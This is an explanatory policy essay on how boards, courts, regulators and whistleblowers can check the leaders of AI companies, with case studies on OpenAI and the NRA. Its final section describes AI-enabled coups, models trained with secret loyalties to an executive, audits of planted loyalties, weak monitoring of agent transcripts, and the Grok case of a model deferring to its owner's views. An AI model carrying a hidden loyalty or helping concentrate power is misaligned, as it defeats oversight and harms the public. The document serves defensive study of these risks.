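Even a well-designed founder's veto should expire. If a founder had a 5% chance each year of losing interest in the mission, there would be only a 46% chance that they still cared about it after 15 years. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose an expiry date that would give the decision to investors, but in a company with a mission, the veto should pass to the trust or nonprofit instead.

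### Locks worth adding

Directors can add most of these protections by contract or charter amendment while relations with the chief executive are good.

1. **Cover every route to the same result.** A rule against amending the mission should also apply to mergers, large transfers of staff or technology to another company, exclusive licences and a move to another state. The lawyers should try to defeat the draft before the board adopts it.
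2. **Give the deciding vote to people who don't gain.** In 2019 OpenAI said that only directors without a financial stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Its Foundation could now require the consent of both Kolter and Christiano, or their successors, before it gives up any Class N rights. They might block a sensible change, so the rule should let a named outsider break the deadlock.
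3. **Make the change slow and public.** Six months' notice, with the full text and the reasons, would give staff, regulators and donors time to object. A real emergency may not allow six months, but the board can keep a shorter route for raising money that leaves the safeguards alone.
4. **Refuse money that depends on removing a safeguard.** If the company can't afford to refuse, directors without equity should negotiate the condition and get at least one offer without it, even at a lower price. They will then know what the safeguard costs.
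5. **Keep dissents.** A director who votes against a structural change should write a page of reasons, attach it to the minutes and send a copy to any official who supervises the organisation. Had Karnofsky done this, nobody would need to rely on memory.

Some protections work better if the company can't alter them. Fan and Nguyen, who studied the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose that corporate law require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. No leader could then abolish the committee by amending the charter, but a chief executive could still influence who sat on it. The requirement would probably have to be in federal law, because a company could avoid a state law by moving to a state without one.

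Safeguards can also be too hard to undo. If nobody had been able to change OpenAI's original structure, it might have remained a small charity while companies without its commitments built the technology. The people who wrote its rules in 2015 did not know how much computing power would cost, and whoever writes such rules today will get something equally important wrong. A board should be able to correct such mistakes, but it should have to explain each correction to people who gain nothing from it.

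## Using courts, regulators, auditors and whistleblowers

A company's charter protects people only if someone can enforce it. When directors are no longer willing or able to do so, enforcement depends on courts, regulators, auditors and whistleblowers. Few of them can dismiss a chief executive, and most act slowly.

| Who | What they can do | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder in a Delaware company | Obtain board papers, get a ruling on who lawfully holds office, sue for losses | Weeks or months for papers and rulings on office, often years for losses |
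| Donor to a nonprofit | Sue, if a court accepts that donors may | 21 months from federal filing to verdict in Musk's case |
| State attorney general | Demand records, seek repayment and bans, set conditions on a restructuring | About a year for OpenAI's restructuring, nearly four years to ban the head of the National Rifle Association |
| Financial auditor of a listed company | Report serious illegal acts to the securities regulator if the board does nothing | Days, once the board has failed to act |
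| Employee | Warn directors or officials | A day, if the employee dares |

Shareholders should make more use of their right to see board papers. Under Delaware law, a shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, can demand minutes and the papers directors received, and can sue if the company has not complied within five business days. Since Delaware amended the law in 2025, the right seldom extends to emails. A shareholder could therefore learn what an executive told the board about a safety test, but would need another source to check whether it was true.

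Delaware's Court of Chancery can rule quickly on whether someone lawfully holds office. Such a ruling would help a board whose dismissed chief executive refuses to leave, but not one that has lost its staff's support, as OpenAI's board had in 2023.

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

According to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), Elon Musk asked a federal court in California to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its own nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles, and unwind the restructuring.

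Musk dropped his fraud claims just before trial, which left two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint (Fortune, 2026). One was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by taking his $38 million for a charitable purpose and using it for another, and the other was that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves. In a linked claim, he accused Microsoft of helping. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Two law professors also testified that they saw no problem with its commercial arm (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

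On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day. Musk's charitable trust claim had a three-year time limit and he filed in August 2024, so he could not rely on harm from before August 2021. The cut-off dates for the other two claims were August 2022 and November 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

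Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment led OpenAI to remove its profit caps. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had created its commercial arm in 2019. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the judge twice declined to settle the timing before trial because it depended on disputed facts.

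Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when control is lost gradually. Each step may look too small to sue over, and by the time the steps add up, it may be too late to challenge the first ones. A concerned donor or shareholder can ask the company for a tolling agreement, a contract that pauses the time limit while the two sides talk. If the company refuses, they know they must sue in time or drop the matter.

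The jurors found that Musk had sued too late and stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" because he took it to mean that Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. He may be right about Musk's motives, but that would not make the claims false.

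A donor who sued on time would face other obstacles. OpenAI (2025) argued in a pretrial motion that Musk had no legal right to enforce a charitable trust. Atkins (2026) reports in *'Constantly Shifting': Judge Rips Musk, OpenAI As Trial Nears* that, a month before the verdict, the judge doubted whether she had the authority to grant what Musk wanted.

The court was also too slow to stop the restructuring. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block it while the case went on. At an earlier hearing she had called Musk's claim of irreparable harm a "stretch" and said that tens of millions of dollars was a lot to put in "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025). The restructuring took effect that October, seven months before the verdict, so a win for Musk would have meant undoing a completed deal. Future donors should put their conditions in a written contract that specifies who can enforce them.

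Musk said he would appeal. The day after the verdict, he asked the judge for a final judgment on the claims she had dismissed, so that he could appeal without waiting for his remaining antitrust claims to be resolved. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary that follows the case into August 2026, reports that she had not entered one and he had not filed a notice of appeal. MLex (2026) reported that in July she appointed another federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate the remaining claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) notes that an appeal would be difficult because the finding that Musk sued too late is one of fact. Headlines about an appeal by Musk's company xAI refer to a separate trade-secrets case.

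The lawsuit stopped nothing, but it made public much of the evidence about November 2023. The lawyer James Rubinowitz said in Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* that OpenAI had won but still left "the worst documentary evidence about its governance" in the public record.

### New York and the National Rifle Association

Attorneys general do not have to prove that they have the right to sue, because supervising charities is part of their job. New York's case against the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, shows what they can achieve against an entrenched executive and how long it takes. Wayne LaPierre had run the NRA for more than 30 years. Letitia James, the state's attorney general, sued it and several of its officers in August 2020, after a 15-month investigation, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

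James accused LaPierre and other executives of spending the NRA's money on lavish travel, gifts for friends, and consulting contracts for former employees. In February 2024 a jury found that LaPierre had breached his duties and cost the NRA $5.4 million, of which he had repaid about $1 million. The jury also found that the NRA had failed to oversee its charitable funds, failed to protect whistleblowers, and submitted false filings, according to Finger Lakes Daily News' *NY Court Upholds $4.3M Judgment Against LaPierre*.

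The strongest evidence of capture comes from the NRA's bankruptcy filing in Texas in January 2021. The NRA was solvent and, according to the law firm Weil, in its best financial condition for years. Its opponents said that LaPierre had authorised the filing alone. According to King & Spalding, another law firm, he relied on an employment agreement from eight days earlier. Judge Harlin Hale dismissed the case in May, finding that the NRA had filed to escape New York's lawsuit. He called LaPierre's exclusion of most of the board, the finance chief and the general counsel "nothing less than shocking", according to the Texas Lawbook. Some directors later supported the filing, but they had been given no chance to refuse it.

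One director, Phillip Journey, asked Hale to appoint an examiner to investigate the NRA's management. Hale declined, partly because an examiner might put off members and donors. But he warned that another bankruptcy filing could lead him to appoint a trustee.

The New York courts granted some of what James wanted and refused the most drastic remedies.

| Remedy | Outcome | Court's main reason |
|---|---|---|
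| Dissolve the NRA | Refused, March 2022 | James had not alleged the kind of public harm that would justify it |
| Appoint an outside monitor | Refused, July 2024 | Cost, disruption and the risk of chilling speech |
| Bar LaPierre from office | Granted for ten years, July 2024 | Serving as an officer of a nonprofit is a privilege, not a right |
| Make LaPierre repay the losses | $4.35 million plus interest, December 2024 | The NRA should get its money back |
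| Change how the NRA governs itself | 13 reforms ordered and 7 refused, December 2024 | The 13 would help prevent further violations |

Judge Joel Cohen, who made these rulings, wrote in 2022 that the allegations, if true, told "a grim story of greed, self-dealing, and lax financial oversight" (The NonProfit Times, *Judge Rules N.Y. Can’t Dissolve NRA*). But closing the organisation would have punished members for what their leaders did. NPR's *New York judge issues 10-year ban to former NRA head Wayne LaPierre* (2024) covers his reasons for refusing a monitor.

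The smaller remedies may be more useful to other boards. Insurance Journal (2024) lists a permanent ban from the audit committee for everyone who served on it between 2014 and 2022. The whole board must now elect that committee, which the board's president used to pick. Cohen also required court approval for any settlement of LaPierre's debt, so that friendly directors could not quietly forgive it. In June 2026 the appeals court, the Appellate Division, First Department, upheld this condition in *People v National Rifle Assn. of Am., Inc* (2026) because of LaPierre's decades of control. It also rejected his argument that resigning had ended the request to ban him.

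Wayne LaPierre, head of the National Rifle Association, announced his resignation in January 2024, just before the trial and 41 months after New York Attorney General Letitia James sued. An AI company could release several generations of models in that time. James's case also concerned misspent money, which leaves financial records. An executive who misleads directors about a safety test may take no money, and a company whose value is soaring will struggle to show that the deception caused it a loss.

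An attorney general can act faster when a company needs something from the state, as OpenAI did when it restructured. Attorneys general can also protect an affiliated charity. The D.C. Attorney General found that the NRA had drawn on the NRA Foundation for grants and loans when it was short of money. A settlement required the foundation to form an audit committee, work with an external auditor and adopt a new conflict-of-interest policy. A foundation that controls an AI company could adopt those terms without waiting for a lawsuit.

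### What the law protects staff for reporting

Attorneys general and courts usually learn about misconduct from insiders. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees at companies that develop the most powerful AI models when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. The employees need reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's other rules. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control.

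A less well-known provision, and the most useful one for a board, requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel and to share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer, the company need not share it with that officer. Independent directors should ask for these reports in full and have their own lawyer check that nobody in management has filtered them.

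SB 53 would have covered few of the complaints about Altman. It protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out contractors and most people in finance or law. Misleading a board about an investment would not qualify, because it does not create a catastrophic risk. A false report that a model had passed a safety review might qualify, because large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law does not explicitly list directors among the people an employee may report to, although a court might count a director as a person with authority over the employee. It does not protect employees who go to the press. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size.

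Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of a statute or regulation. Federal law protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can pay informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. But an executive can mislead a board without clearly breaking any of these laws. Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

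### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper reported in Vox (2024) that, until May of that year, OpenAI's equity documents required departing employees to sign a general release within 60 days or lose their vested equity. The release included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and barred employees from revealing that they had signed it. The company could also exclude former staff from the organised share sales that were their main way of turning equity into cash. Employees therefore had more to lose the faster the company had grown and the longer they had worked there, and long-serving employees were also likely to know the most.

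Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. The New York Times (2024) put his equity at about $1.7 million, most of his net worth. After Altman denied knowing about the provision, Piper published company documents from April 2023 that contained such terms and his signature. The signature does not prove that he knew, because chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. It removed the terms and released most former staff from their promises.

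According to the Washington Post, whistleblowers complained to the SEC in July 2024 that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. Federal rules forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop anyone reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. But an employee who fears losing a lot of money may not want to test which parts of an agreement are enforceable.

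Once a year, a board should have its own lawyer read every template for hiring, equity and departure agreements. Adding one sentence to them would prevent most of the harm: "Nothing in any agreement with the company limits what you may tell its directors or a public authority, and no such disclosure can affect your equity."

### Auditors and the White House accord

It is illegal for an officer of a listed company to mislead its financial auditor about the accounts. An auditor who finds a probable illegal act must make sure the audit committee knows. If the act has a material effect on the accounts and the board does not deal with it, the auditor must report this to the board, which then has one business day to tell the SEC. If the board does not, the auditor must resign or give the SEC its report by the next business day. These rules apply to Anthropic now that it has listed, and would apply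 to OpenAI if it listed. An auditor could therefore expose an executive who hides a loss or a payment, but has no reason to check whether a model passed its safety tests.

The White House is trying to extend outside auditing to AI companies. On 29 September 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

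Whether this would expose an executive who misleads the board depends on who the auditor works for. If management picks the auditor, decides what it examines and edits its report, directors will just get another document from management. The NRA had an audit committee throughout the years in question. The accord cannot stop a misleading executive by itself, because directors would still have to act on what the auditor found.

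Independent directors should hire the auditor and be the only people who can dismiss it. The contract could require the auditor to compare each safety statement in the board papers with the original test records, and to send its findings to every independent director on the day management receives them. The auditor should also list any records that management refused to provide.

### The bills before Congress

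Three major proposals would write some outside checks into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Congress had passed none of them by early December.

Evaluations under Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act could contradict what an executive had told directors, but only if the directors saw the results. The act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. An executive who wanted to hide a failed test would have to deceive the regulator as well as the board, which is riskier. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. They would have the best chance of noticing that the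 board papers did not match the test results, although most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

All three proposals address dangerous models, so an executive who misled the board about money, or about a model that turned out to be safe, would have little to fear from them. Congress could easily fix part of this by requiring the regulator to send its findings directly to a company's independent directors. In October, The Next Web reported that Anthropic had circulated its own, milder bill, under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That standard would be hard to meet, and the bill would not help directors learn what an executive had left out.

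### The case against heavier outside power

Officials have political interests too, but an official who dislikes an organisation can still have a good case against it. James called the NRA a terrorist organisation when she was running for attorney general in 2018. Shooting Sports USA, an NRA magazine, describes her lawsuit as politically motivated and the proposed monitor as "invasive", because the monitor would have had access to staff and records and a direct line to her office. The appeals court rejected LaPierre's claim of retaliation because press reports of misconduct came before the investigation, which then found ample evidence.

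In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the NRA pursue its claim that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the NRA because of its views. A regulator who had to approve every new AI model would have far more leverage. They could delay a release until the company changed how its chatbot discussed politics or promised the government better terms, and might never have to put the demand in writing.

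Capture by officials could also protect a bad chief executive. A chief executive who did favours for the administration could tell directors that dismissing him would endanger the next approval, and they could not check. Companies can also influence evaluators, who may come to share a company's views or hope for a job there after working inside it for years. Private lawsuits have a similar weakness, because the people with enough money and motive to bring them are often competitors, as Musk was.

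These objections are strongest against powers that a single official can use without giving reasons, such as approving releases or installing a monitor. They are much weaker against a power to demand records and send them to a company's independent directors, because the board would still make the decision about the chief executive. If a captured board ignored the records, the attorney general could go to court with a dated record of what the directors knew.

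## When an executive also commands advanced AI systems

Courts and regulators act slowly, so people can often check a leader faster by refusing to cooperate. In 1985 Apple's executives sided with John Sculley against Steve Jobs, and in 2024 researchers weakened Emad Mostaque's position at Stability AI by leaving. A chief executive who could run the company with AI systems instead of people would have much less to fear from losing people's support.

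Capable AI shifts power from staff to whoever controls the systems. This could help a board. OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave, and the threat would have been weaker if the directors had controlled AI systems able to carry on the research. But the chief executive is likely to be the one who controls such systems, because few boards have engineers of their own.

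Even a company with no staff would need chips, electricity, customers and money. A leader who replaced researchers with AI would depend more on computing suppliers, and an investor could still push the leader out, as SoftBank did at WeWork.

### How much of the work AI already does

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the companies' own figures. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. In August, about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) were doing research and engineering there at any one time. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development that month, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 days of agents' work for every day of human work.

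Staff still have leverage. Anthropic also reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, and much of the work would soon stall if nobody replied. People still set the direction of research and decide whether to release a model. But the companies expect to automate the whole process in 2027 or 2028. They have a commercial reason to predict fast progress, though the jump from 1% to 26% in six months makes the forecast hard to dismiss.

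People already see very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and staff read about 50 of those flagged. That means staff read at most about one transcript in a million. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about AI systems with harmful goals of their own, but so little human review would also help an executive who gave agents an instruction that an employee would have refused or reported.

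Companies publish these figures voluntarily, and each measures them differently. Directors should therefore ask management every year how much of the planned work could continue if half the research staff left, and who would control the systems doing that work.

### Forethought's argument

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, explains how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. It focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as hacking, strategy and weapons design. Forethought noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems plausible within five or ten years.

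Forethought notes that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes refuse orders. AI workers might obey one person without question, even if nobody plotted it. In one of Forethought's examples, a company trains AI to replace senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management argues that these would harm productivity. The resulting AI workforce will carry out legal orders that the engineers would have refused on ethical grounds.

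AI systems could also have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person's interests over those of their stated operators. Forethought thinks company leaders are most likely to create one, because they have authority over the development process and few employees would be left to notice once AI does most of the research. If these systems help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

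No public evidence shows that an executive has done this. The nearest case is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, it was consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI said the behaviour was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The case still shows that a widely used model can favour its owner's opinions without any notice to users.

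Forethought's remaining worry is exclusive access. A chief executive could demand an unrestricted version of the company's strongest model, perhaps citing productivity or legal risk, while everyone else used a weaker one. Directors would then be overseeing someone with better AI advice than their own, and they might not know that the unrestricted model existed.

Capturing a company would take much less than capturing a country. The executive would need only a way to keep a board of part-time directors from acting, not an army. But an executive who captured a company would still face courts, police and competitors. Forethought's argument is also weaker if several companies stay about equally capable, because their systems could then check one another.

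### A thought experiment and its critics

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, turned this argument into a story. The head of the leading AI company makes its systems secretly loyal to him, and later generations of the systems inherit that loyalty. As government and business come to depend on them, he becomes the real power behind an elected president. The story assumes that one company is far ahead, that developers can give AI the goals they want, that nobody else can check those goals, and that the chief executive wants power.

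Readers doubted several steps. One guessed that quietly biased media would multiply the executive's chances by ten at most, raising a chance of one in a thousand to only about one in a hundred. This reader thought anything more forceful would alert the people who were losing, but accepted that the plan would probably work if the AI were vastly better at politics than any human. Another pointed to plenty of research on nudging large groups, but saw no evidence that AI can get a particular person to do a particular thing.

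The plan would also endanger the executive. A system that has learned to hide one loyalty could use that skill for other purposes, and the executive could not easily tell real obedience from pretence.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also treats superhuman persuasion as speculative and gives more weight to AI that can automate AI research. But ordinary help from AI with analysis and writing could be enough for an executive to mislead a board.

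### How an AI adviser could weaken a board

A chief executive's everyday use of AI could reduce a board's power, even without bad intent. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) shows how, using a mathematical model revised in August 2026.

1. Shareholders choose a board and offer the chief executive a bonus for success. The board may turn out to be tough, and free to dismiss her, or weak, and unable to. Shareholders choose how likely it is to be tough.
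2. The chief executive finds a possible deal and tries to assess it. Without AI, she discovers half the time that she can't.
3. She can ask the directors, who will probably get it right. But asking reveals that she is probably less able than a replacement would be, so a tough board will dismiss her.
4. An AI adviser gives her another option. Its advice is worse than the board's, but she can consult it privately and keep her job.
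5. Shareholders still want her to use the better advice, so they choose a friendlier board to make asking safer.

Let *w* be the executive's bonus, *B* the value she puts on keeping her job, *q* the chance that the board solves the problem, *k* the chance that the AI solves it, and *t* the chance that the board is tough. She asks the board only if *qw* + (1 − *t*)*B* is at least *kw* + *B*. This means *t* can be at most (*q* − *k*)*w*/*B*, a limit that falls as the AI improves.

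AI that makes the chief executive herself more skilled also requires a friendlier board, but for a different reason. Shareholders can get the same effort from her with a smaller bonus, but a smaller bonus gives her less reason to seek help. The table applies the formulas to the illustrative values in Ferreira and Li's charts.

| | No AI | AI solves 20% of the problems she can't | AI also raises her own skill by half |
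|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the board is tough | 50% | 28% | 23% |
| Chance that she is dismissed | 25% | 14% | 8% |
| Bonus, as a share of a successful deal's value | 4.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |

Part of the fall in dismissals in the last column is harmless, because a more skilled executive fails less often. The company also gains from her extra skill. When AI only replaces the board's advice, the company loses value and the executive is no better off, because her lower pay offsets her greater job security.

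In the model, the chief executive keeps sharing information because the board is friendlier. A company that adopted AI without changing its board could expect the chief executive to tell directors less. This could happen at Anthropic if its trustees refused to appoint friendlier directors.

The result depends on several assumptions, including that AI gives no better advice than the directors and that severance pay is capped. If AI gave better advice, the executive would stop consulting the directors. Without the cap, the company could promise her enough severance that she could safely be candid, and still keep a tough board, provided that replacing a weak executive was worth more to the company than the job was to her.

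Directors can use AI too, but it has to improve their advice by more than it helps the chief executive. Using the table's numbers, if AI solves 20% of the problems the chief executive can't solve herself, the board's own success rate would have to rise from 60% to 92% to make a 50% chance of toughness workable again. Ferreira doubts that boards will gain more from AI than chief executives will. He points out, writing for the corporate governance network ECGI, that chief executives use AI daily while most independent directors are part-time.

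The model predicts no benefit from directors using AI to discover deals that the chief executive has not mentioned, because her contract already gives her reason to disclose them. This prediction assumes that a contract cannot penalise concealment. Ferreira and Li accept that penalties based on verifiable evidence would make it easier to get her to share information, which is a reason to keep original documents and a dated log. A board could also require that its papers include any AI assessment she relied on for a large deal and the questions she asked it.

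The model is theoretical, so its percentages are not forecasts. It also assumes that shareholders deliberately choose a friendly board, whereas executives can make a board friendlier themselves, for example by flattery. Two experiments that Ferreira and Li cite suggest that AI already affects candour and judgement. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro found that people with an AI answer available largely stopped saying "I don't know", and became more confident but were right less often. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright found that generative AI made people 4% to 9% less accurate at screening applicants, because weaker candidates could write like experts. Neither experiment involved a board, but directors also judge people partly by polished documents.

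### Controlling access and changes

Forethought wants companies to protect their strongest models even from senior executives. People would use versions without the normal restrictions only through a system that logs each request, and access could require several people's permission. The company would also share its strongest capabilities with employees, auditors and officials, so that no small group had them alone. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* supports sharing powerful capabilities widely but warns that this carries its own risks.

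Logs are of little use if nobody reads them, but one person's logs are manageable. A chief executive who opened 30 sessions a day would produce about 11,000 a year. An engineer working for the board could read a sample of a few hundred, plus every session that involved changing a model or switching off a monitor. Some sessions would cover lawsuits or staff pay, so the board's own lawyer should hold the records.

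To stop one person from secretly changing a model, Forethought proposes that separate human teams control different stages of development and that several people review the code. The company would also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and store copies in several places. A fingerprint reveals later tampering, but not a loyalty that was already in the model when the fingerprint was taken. Each change to a model's standing instructions should also require two human approvals and be permanently recorded. A second approval adds very little protection if the reviewers are AI agents that answer to the chief executive.

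Ordinary computer security has used these methods for years, but there seems to be no published test of whether they would stop the head of an AI company. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expresses doubt about whether the leading companies have the necessary logging and monitoring. Forethought suggests having a team try to get past the controls. Independent directors could commission this test once a year and give the team the same permissions as the chief executive.

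### Testing for hidden loyalties

According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, public scrutiny may be able to deal with a loyalty that a company states openly in its rules, but hidden loyalties need technical tests. In an early test, described in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small open models a hidden loyalty to a politician and then tried to expose it by questioning them. Questions that did not name the politician revealed nothing, and even with the name, the best technique succeeded in only 17% of attempts.

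Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read samples from three sets of data in which planted examples were fairly rare. It gave its highest rating for concern to 15 samples, 9 of which were planted. That would give an investigator a useful lead, but the numbers are tiny. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* also warns that data can look innocent and still influence a model. Lamerton and Roger did not try examining a model's inner workings, which may work better. They also used small models, so their results do not show how well any test would work on the strongest systems.

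There are reasons to be more hopeful about secret loyalties than about AI that develops bad goals by accident. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives five:

- The method for creating a loyalty may also suggest how to detect it.
- Investigators can look for the human's instructions instead of trying to understand everything the AI does.
- Different companies' models are unlikely to serve the same person, so they can check each other.
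- Catching the culprit once makes another attempt much harder.
- The list of likely beneficiaries is short, with perhaps 25 people at the top.

A board that suspects its own chief executive has only one name to test, although Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that knowing the name is not enough. Catching the culprit also helps only if somebody can dismiss them. In a captured company, an auditor might prove that an AI system is loyal to the executive, and the executive might stay anyway. Where the law allows, the auditor should therefore report to a public authority as well as to the independent directors.

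### Rules that tell models to refuse

Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how Claude should behave. Under this constitution, as quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". Anthropic also intends its more detailed guidelines never to conflict with the constitution, so on paper an executive could not override the rule by issuing a guideline.

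*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 American and Chinese models respond to requests about power. The models refused 23.6% of requests in which the user would take power from someone else. They refused 13.8% when the target was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society. Across all power-related requests, the models' average refusal rates ranged from 1.0% to 35.1%.

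These rates do not show how often a model would help with an illegitimate seizure of power. Some of the goals were ordinary, such as a promotion that would displace a superior, and a good assistant should often help with those. None of the requests specified a means, and Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning. An executive might also use an internal version that the company has trained never to refuse. A better test would give the models that executives use clearly illegitimate requests labelled as coming from the chief executive.

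Published rules let outsiders notice when a model breaks them, but the company can rewrite them. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) argues that Anthropic's constitutional language risks obscuring who holds power over Claude's behaviour. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi argues that it would be a mistake to make the whole constitution hard to change at this stage, because it is an early draft and circumstances will change quickly.

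A board could protect only the passage on illegitimate power. Directors whom the chief executive did not choose would have to approve any change to it and any internal model exempt from it. At Anthropic, the directors elected by the trust could do this. The company would publish each change before it took effect and tell those directors which people were using the exempt models.
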